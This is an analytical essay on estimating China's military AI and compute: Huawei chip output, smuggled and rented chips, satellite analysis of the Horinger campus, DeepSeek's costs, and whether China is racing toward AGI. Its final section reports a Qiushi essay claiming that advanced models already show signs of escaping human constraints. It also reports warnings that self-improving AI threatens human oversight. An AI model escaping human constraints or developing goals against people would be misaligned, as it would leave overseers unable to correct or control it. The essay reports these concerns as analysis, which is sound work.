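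The Pentagon's claim that China wants to displace the United States is harder to trace to Chinese statements. The report's strategy chapter quotes milder goals, including a "world-class" military and greater power to shape events by 2049. A government with those goals might well want to overtake the United States, but it might also settle for being too strong for anyone to coerce. Chinese military planning does treat the United States as the "strong enemy" and measures the PLA against it. That is some evidence that China wants to overtake the United States, but a weaker country that feared an American attack would also measure itself against American forces.

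The tone of these reports can change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon's report highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilise relations, whereas recent editions had stressed the looming challenge of China's build-up. The preface says relations with China are stronger than they have been for many years, but the executive summary on the next page warns that a "historic military buildup" has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable. An analyst who compares the level of alarm from year to year might be measuring changes in American diplomacy.

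### Whether Americans exaggerate the threat

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that the United States could repeat the errors of the bomber and missile gaps with AI. Some of the conditions are similar. Evidence about the PLA's use of AI is patchy, military services and companies in the United States stand to gain from a large Chinese threat, and China's leaders say openly that they want to lead. An exaggerated estimate of military AI could last longer, because satellites eventually showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, but they cannot count copies of a program.

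In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) argue more broadly that American analysts of China concentrate on military, economic and technological strength because they can measure it, and then extrapolate "maximalist ambitions" from it. Michael Swaine, a specialist on the Chinese military, has made a similar argument. Scobell and He think Chinese leaders care most about keeping the Communist Party in power and the country united, and see the United States as the main danger to both. Much of what China builds is therefore, in their view, a response to a perceived threat, though they accept that the challenge to American interests is "very real".

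The preface to the Pentagon report contains an example of the reasoning they object to. It notes that China's military currently focuses on the chain of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, then calls it "logical" that China's military power will grow towards worldwide reach as the country grows richer. That may be true, and the report points out that China says it wants a world-class military by 2049. But wealth alone does not determine how much of it a government will spend on distant operations. Japan grew very rich in the second half of the twentieth century without trying to build a military with worldwide reach.

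The complaint applies less to the intelligence agencies, which described a PLA that was getting stronger but still judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Neglecting intentions can also make analysts underestimate a rival. Scobell and He write that when the United States imposed 125% tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, Washington assumed that a country so dependent on exports would give in. Beijing retaliated because looking weak in front of its own people would have hurt it more than losing the trade.

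Scobell and He recommend reading what the Chinese government publishes, including a May 2025 white paper on national security, and comparing material for foreign readers with material for officials at home. This is sensible, but it works better for some questions than others. China's armed forces have long declared that they will not attack unless attacked first. A government with purely defensive aims would say this, but so would one that was preparing to seize Taiwan and planned to describe the war as a response to provocation. The declaration therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning it does little to distinguish between the two. Official texts are more informative when they commit scarce resources or admit a weakness, as the published complaints about the PLA's language skills do. Scobell and He's article is also mainly about trade and Taiwan, and it does not test whether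 analysts have misjudged military AI.

Critics on the other side think the official assessments are too mild. Montgomery and Yang's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), a commentary for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that America's adversaries are counting on it to keep underestimating them, and that this year's threat assessment does so. They object that the assessment hedges on Chinese strategy towards Taiwan and on cyber operations already under way. They have little quarrel with what it says about AI, and they credit the agencies with recognising that AI makes an adversary's other operations more effective, so their criticism is weak evidence that the agencies have underrated the PLA's AI. FDD's own reading of the Pentagon report, *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025),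 emphasises the PLA's growing reliance on AI, but that reliance could be growing from a very low level.

Cold War experience supports Shanahan's warning, but it doesn't show that today's estimates are too high. Washington expected too many Soviet missiles in 1960 and too few five years later, a pattern that Halperin and Stone thought typical of new weapons. The published contracts suggest that in 2023 and 2024 much of the PLA's use of AI was still in trials, at least outside its classified programmes. If the pattern holds, American estimates are now more likely to exaggerate how much working AI Chinese units have than how much they will eventually want. Software might break the pattern, however, because copying a working program for the rest of the army takes far less time than building a missile silo.

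## Counting China's chips and data centres

Training or running an advanced AI model requires specialised chips, which are easier to count from outside than software because they leave traces in factories, company accounts, court records and buildings. Analysts outside China use this evidence to estimate the country's compute, the processing capacity it has for AI. They usually count in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The unit can mislead because it ignores memory and software. For example, the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

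### From wafers to working chips

To estimate domestic production, an analyst starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints many dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips). The analyst estimates how many wafers a factory uses for AI chips, then multiplies by the number of dies on each wafer and by the yield, the fraction of dies that work. Suppose a wafer holds 80 large dies. The bank Mizuho put the yield for Huawei's Ascend 910C at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). At that rate, 24 dies would work, enough for 12 chips, since each 910C contains two dies.

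The analyst then adds legal and smuggled imports and estimates what share of the chips is installed and in use. That share can be well below 100%. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes a temporary glut in China and "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips.

Errors multiply along such a chain of estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country makes between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers a year, gets 10 to 20 finished chips from each, and has between 40% and 80% of them running. The top of each range is twice the bottom, so the number of chips running could be anywhere from 400,000 to 3.2 million, a factor of eight. The total reaches either extreme only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the equivalent range for the total spans a factor of only about 3.3. But if all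 three guesses rest on one biased source, the uncertainty is closer to the full factor of eight.

Multiplying wafers by yield also overstates output when another part is scarce. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its dies, so a memory shortage can limit output even when dies are plentiful. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to make enough dies that year for a million of Huawei's 910C chips and almost half a million of the older 910Bs. They thought a shortage of memory would limit Huawei to 805,000 chips in all.

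American estimators made a similar calculation for Soviet missiles in 1960, but they had to assume that the assembly plants existed. The Chinese factories are known to exist, and analysts disagree about how much they produce.

### Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest published figure for Huawei's Ascend production in 2025 came from Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department. He told Congress that China could make at most 200,000 chips, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. TrendForce compared a similar figure from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, with a Wall Street Journal report of planned deliveries four times as large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has collected several other estimates.

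| Origin of the estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 at most | Possibly only chips made entirely in China |
| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | The 910C alone |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | All models in the 910 series |
| Wall Street Journal | Over 800,000 | Planned deliveries of the 910B and 910C |
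| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs |

Much of the gap probably comes from foreign parts. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in violation of American export controls. Chinese buyers had also stockpiled Korean memory. Samsung alone shipped them seven million stacks in the month after America announced new controls in December 2024, before the controls were enforced. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have left out these foreign parts and counted only what China could make unaided. If so, its figure of 200,000 covered less than most listeners assumed. The department also administers the export controls, so it had a reason to favour a figure that made them look effective.

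Later evidence supports the high estimates. The market research firm IDC estimates that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to data that Reuters reviewed and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) published. That is within 1% of the SemiAnalysis figure, though some of the closeness must be luck. IDC's total for all Chinese vendors is 1.65 million AI chips. A forecast in DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* implies about 900,000 for the same year, perhaps because it covers only high-end chips.

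SemiAnalysis counted well at the time but seems to have done much worse in forecasting 2026, as happened with estimates of Soviet bombers in 1957. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's foreign memory to run out and thought that, without smuggling, Chinese suppliers could provide enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000. Epoch AI's data put total sales of the 910C at about 650,000 by the end of 2025, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives 907,000 by the end of March. Unless Epoch AI revised its earlier figures in between, Huawei sold roughly as many in three months as SemiAnalysis had forecast for the year. Memory was still scarce, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much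 as Huawei in 2026.

### The national total

ChinaTalk's analysis adds four kinds of supply to estimate how much compute China had by early 2026.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
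| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the total's range are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. If the errors are independent, that is too wide for a 90% range, because overestimates in some rows would offset underestimates in others. A rough calculation assuming independence gives 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still be prudent, since it allows for errors that nobody thought to model.

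An estimate of chip smuggling can depend heavily on one unknown, the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The researchers then had to guess the detection rate. They considered rates from 10% to 80%, which would imply totals from 3 million down to 375,000 if every allegation were true. A second method multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by what each might sell. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's lower estimate is just as fragile. News of one American case, against staff of the server maker Supermicro, raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

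Corvino, in a companion article also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, worked from demand, estimating how many chips China would need for everything it does with AI. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, as ChinaTalk suggests, because the two analysts compared notes only after they had finished. But Corvino's inputs are also rough. For example, he assumes that Chinese businesses use AI through programming interfaces about 40% as much as American ones do.

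A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese official's speech that gave the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, a measure of arithmetic speed. An H100 runs at about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers. The total is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit numbers, or about 800,000 if the official meant 8-bit numbers. The first figure is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, and the second is less than half of it.

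### DeepSeek in early 2025

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 started an argument over how many chips the company had. DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that the final training of V3, the model it built R1 on, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, that came to $5.6 million. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators repeated it as the full cost of the model.

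Outsiders could check part of the claim. V3 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The training computation, spread over the reported hours, comes to about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, or a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Large training runs often reach about that share of peak speed, so the reported chip time was believable. Anyone could confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but they had to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text.

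Alexandr Wang, the head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred it from buying. Scale AI sold services to DeepSeek's American competitors. SemiAnalysis soon gave a more careful estimate of 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. That is also about 50,000 chips, but they are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure. SemiAnalysis put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion.

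The $5.6 million was the price of a single training run and the $1.6 billion was the cost of DeepSeek's equipment, but people argued as though the two figures were competing estimates of the same thing. A developer with 50,000 chips could easily use 4% of them for its final run and the rest for experiments and serving customers. People who took the smaller figure as the whole cost concluded that compute hardly mattered, while some who doubted it concluded that DeepSeek must have lied.

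In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000 on 512 H800s, and it acknowledged using older A100 chips in preparatory work. Neither paper gave the company's total stock of chips. American officials alleged that DeepSeek had obtained banned H100s, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about the company's computing infrastructure, but such claims need checking against other evidence and cannot replace an inventory.

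DeepSeek's training cost has therefore held up as a narrow claim, but the size of its chip stock is less certain. The company seems to have been short of suitable chips afterwards. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that trying to use Huawei chips had delayed its next model. A year later, DeepSeek was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

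### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei already has a large AI campus at Horinger, in the same region. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI estimated its compute in November 2026 mainly from photographs of its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling units on a building indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

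The images also gave clues to which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists water vapour above cooling towers, parked cars, and coloured ghost images around the fans. The ghost images appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings looked operational. Operators in the district had reportedly filled about 76% of their racks, and the researchers used that figure to estimate that 170 megawatts were in use.

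No photograph showed which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from which chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened, and calculated that the site held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. This comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has about 7% as much computing power, with a range of 3% to 13%, so it is far smaller even at the top of that range. The gap would look smaller if measured by power alone, since Horinger uses 18% as much electricity as Colossus 2. Nvidia's chips do about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger's.

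Colossus 2 can also be used to test the method, because SpaceX disclosed the data centre's chips and power when it filed to sell shares. For June 2026, Epoch AI derived about 830 megawatts from the filing, 850 from the cooling equipment and 900 from the gas turbines. The three figures are close, although the researchers could see the filing while they worked. They have no similarly detailed information to check their work on Horinger.

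The 7% compares two sites, and the gap between the countries depends on the measure used. Horinger holds about 3% of ChinaTalk's national total, which is itself about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. For new production alone, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

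These methods can set an upper limit on what a site could do. A campus with at most 141,000 H100-equivalents cannot host a training run that needs a million. But they do not show what the chips are computing or for whom. Cottier and Bye write only that Horinger "likely" has many kinds of users, and Huawei's documents describe servers for training and running large models, which a bank, a chatbot company and an army might all want. Epoch AI can name the users of Colossus 2 (Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division) because the companies announced them. Anthropic began using the site in June 2026, which required no change visible to satellites. The PLA could likewise rent a floor at Horinger without satellites detecting it, and only inspection of the workloads or a source inside would reveal it.

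### Rented chips and borrowed answers

Chinese companies get some of their compute by renting advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, many of them in South-East Asia. American rules long permitted most of this. ChinaTalk estimates this supply at about a million H100-equivalents, which makes it the largest of the four sources. It is also the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

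The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from training large models on chips rented abroad, though ChinaTalk suggests it would. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the customer's distance matters little. A better reason to discount rented compute is that a foreign government can cut it off. Rented machines are also poorly suited to secret military work, since their owner might notice it. Heavy renting therefore fits commercial aims somewhat better than a military crash programme, though a developer could train a model abroad and bring the finished model home for the army to use.

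Distillation makes it harder to infer compute from a model's quality. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers, which can take far less compute than developing the same abilities independently. An analyst judging by a Chinese model's quality may therefore overestimate how many chips were used to train it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In Nature, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but accepted that web pages in its training data might have contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

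On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

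Events may partly settle that disagreement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may trail their competitors by up to nine months. If the gap stays small after the restrictions take hold, Chinese developers were less dependent on American chips and model outputs than the US government believed. If it widens, analysts will struggle to tell which of the three restrictions mattered most.

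## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Many American officials and technology executives believe that China is using its chips and data centres to build AGI before the United States does. Other analysts think the Chinese government mainly wants AI to make factories, hospitals and offices more productive. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds machines it cannot control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. People who defended American AI strategy to him this way often began by saying they were not experts on China.

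### Four explanations

China's leaders may be concentrating AI investment on reaching AGI first because they believe it is close and would be decisive. Or they may be aiming for the adoption of AI throughout the economy, and regard AGI as distant or secondary. The investment could also reflect a race among companies whose founders want AGI for their own reasons, without direction from the state. Finally, the government may be hedging by putting most of its effort into adoption while keeping a modest stake in AGI in case it proves feasible.

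| Explanation | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| State-led sprint | The best chips and researchers in a few projects under state control, with growing secrecy |
| Industrial adoption | Money spread over many sectors, cheap models, and targets for how widely people use them |
| Race among companies | Talk of AGI from founders more than from officials, and rival firms duplicating each other's work |
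| Hedge | Mostly the signs of adoption, plus some public money for AGI research and freedom for companies to pursue it |

More than one of these can be true, because officials, founders and investors in China want different things. ChinaTalk made this point in April 2025, in a debate between a "believer" and a "skeptic". It judged the skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government.

### What the government has said and funded

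China's main AI policy, AI+, promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, scientific research, education, health care and other fields. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most. He thinks Xi sees AI as an aid to a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge each development by whether it brings AGI closer.

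The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute gives these counts in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. All four explanations predict more mentions of AI, so the passage on AGI is more useful for choosing between them. It encourages only the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, does not mention AGI. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years would probably have put it in both documents.

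The Chinese term in that passage, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. China's top leaders first used it in the spring of 2023, when the Politburo called for its development. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that everyone was then discussing ChatGPT and human-level AI, so the Politburo must have meant AGI. But a couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the party newspaper, explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks and said it was at an early stage. The believer has better evidence from February 2025, when Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the same newspaper that the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI. He called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". This was one adviser's opinion, although the party's newspaper published it.

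The government has spread its money widely. The $300 million AI "megaproject" that followed the national plan of 2017 ended up paying for dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's statement, the industry ministry listed AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to set up data centres with just 1,024 chips by 2025. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, and its chairman named computing centres as a priority. That is a large sum, but the bank also intended it for robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft, and state banks tend to avoid risky research.

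One item in the new plan, a National Unified Computing Power Network, resembles preparation for a sprint because it would pool computing capacity from across the country. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres, many of which local governments had built without checking whether anyone needed them. Sharing spare capacity among many customers is very different from reserving it for one project, although a government that had built such a network could later use it to reserve capacity. The plan also proposes to "explore" building ultra-large computing clusters. Industry would have uses for these too, so they fit a hedge at least as well as a sprint.

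It is less clear that the adoption policy is working. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys that contradict one another. In the first, from 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones were using generative AI. A McKinsey survey the next year found almost no difference between Greater China and North America. Microsoft then estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. China has a large lead in factory robots, with about two million in operation in 2024 compared with America's 394,000. Poor adoption would not suggest that the government secretly wanted something else, because a government can want adoption and fail to get it.

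### What the companies want

The founders are much more direct about AGI than the government. "Our destination is AGI," says Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has spoken of planning for AGI with the aim of leading the world, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it the only thing worth doing in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, calls AGI his company's "ultimate goal" and gives a commercial reason. He expects it to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, and reasons that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output.

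Founders also say such things to attract investors and engineers, but their statements are still fairly good evidence of a race among companies. DeepSeek's aim appears sincere. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, in which Liang expressed the same commitment to AGI as he does in public. But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

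It is harder to tell how strongly the state supports these ambitions. Soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The sceptic replies that companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The premier had met Liang to discuss that year's work report, which promoted wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones but not AGI. The meetings are weak evidence for either side, because a leader who wanted to show support for private business would have invited DeepSeek whatever he thought of AGI.

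The government does influence companies through money. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips because large public contracts required it. But Sun stresses that the state is not telling firms which models to build. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises leading companies "greater autonomy" over their technical methods on state-funded projects. A government racing to build AGI would be more likely to dictate those methods, or at least to stop rival laboratories from using scarce chips on the same experiments.

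### Few chips or little interest

Sceptics often point to the gap in spending between Chinese and American companies. In early 2025, Alibaba announced plans to invest $52.4 billion over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. It was then the largest investment in AI infrastructure by a private Chinese company. In 2024 alone, Amazon spent $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. The gap has probably widened since. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The average per company is more than nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

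But American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so a small budget is ambiguous evidence of their intentions. A company desperate to build AGI and one with only a mild interest in it might end up with clusters of the same size. People who believe China is racing to build AGI say that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they had the chips.

The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among many small sites and left many of them underused. This is a better argument than the one from total spending, because it is based on what China did with its chips. It is still not decisive, since chips of different makes and quality are not interchangeable, and companies also need chips to serve their existing customers.

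Part of the sceptic's case is also out of date. In April 2025 nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. By late 2026 Huawei had roughly that many of its own, weaker chips at its Horinger campus, and DeepSeek was reportedly planning a cluster of 160,000. If Chinese companies build larger clusters as chips become available, a shortage of chips was at least part of what held them back. But Horinger probably has many users, so it is poor evidence of a single effort to build AGI.

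Beijing's own restrictions on imports are more informative. The United States relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, but Brookings reports that the Chinese government then limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. Leaders who expected AGI in a year or two would be unlikely to turn away some of the best chips they could buy, but they might do so if they expected a contest lasting ten years or more, because domestic factories would be safe from any later American embargo. The import limits are therefore good evidence that China is not racing to build AGI within a year or two, but only weak evidence against a longer race.

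Chinese AI companies also have less money to draw on than American ones. CSIS calculates that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi had a combined market value of $1.22 trillion in January 2026, less than Tesla alone. By early 2025 Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI, while Moonshot had received $1 billion from Alibaba. Some of this difference reflects disbelief in AGI. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor, called its advocates delusional in 2024, then said a year later that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe". But Chinese investors would have had less to spend even if they had been as convinced as American ones.

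The absence of giant computing clusters in China may also be weaker evidence about its ambitions than Americans assume. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine a sudden advance in software, which would need enormous clusters. Each country's idea of AGI suits what it already has, since China has a strong robotics industry and few advanced chips. If Qian is right, the explanations are also harder to tell apart, because a programme to reach AGI through robots would look much like industrial adoption.

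### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's nearly 800-page report for evidence of this and found none. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending the American programme.

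The commission could have defended its proposal without that evidence. If AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, the United States might want it first whatever China was doing. But that argument is about what AGI could do, not what Chinese leaders intend. It also leaves out the possibility that an American crash programme would persuade them to start one. The original Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German atomic bomb, and late in 1944 American investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one.

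Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion and largely agrees with it. The paper points out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compares it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

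Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that one of the few beliefs Trump and Joe Biden shared was that the choice is between American leadership in AI and a world dominated by communist China. Like the commission's recommendation, these statements are mostly about what would happen if China won.

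A story can be true even if its promoters benefit from it. The Air Force stood to gain from warnings about Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union did eventually build more than a thousand of them. Chinese official language also includes some talk of rivalry. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan refers to "fierce international competition" and borrows the military phrase "storm heavily fortified positions". He told Thompson that he was an "outlier" in thinking Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers who can let American labs solve the hard safety problems and then borrow the solutions. Chinese leaders might also play down a race in public to avoid alarming Washington, which is how the believer interprets Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition".

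These replies weaken the broad claim that talk of an AI race is an American invention, but they do less to weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which concerns superintelligence and lasting dominance. Alibaba can want the world's largest industry, and the government can want to lead in AI, without either planning to dominate the world through superintelligence. Nobody has produced a Chinese document that sets out such a plan. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* goes further and describes the government's strategy as long-term development.

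Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Part of their case against the race story is that Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which suggests that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

### Self-improving AI and the Qiushi essay

In 2026 Chinese laboratories began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then repeat the process. In June, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap after Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its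 successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026). Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Zhipu's Tang Jie has called self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning of the risks to human oversight. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Chinese laboratories are thus taking up the software route to AGI that Qian described as more typically American. This change strengthens the case that companies are racing much more than the case that the state is leading a sprint. Soviet computer scientists in the 1960s also wrote confidently about a project that their government never properly funded. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). If so, they may expect AGI to be a very valuable product but not to decide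 who runs the world.

In September, American AI executives called for slower development. Beijing rejected the idea and publicly maintained that American fears were overdone. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes this reaction as a rebuff to "fearmongering". At the same time, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). China's refusal to slow down is weak evidence that it is racing to build AGI, because a country that is behind would not want to freeze the gap, whether it hoped to build AGI or only to sell cheap models.

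On 16 November an essay by Qing Yuan in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers read the phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a burst of intelligence. Sheehan nevertheless called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

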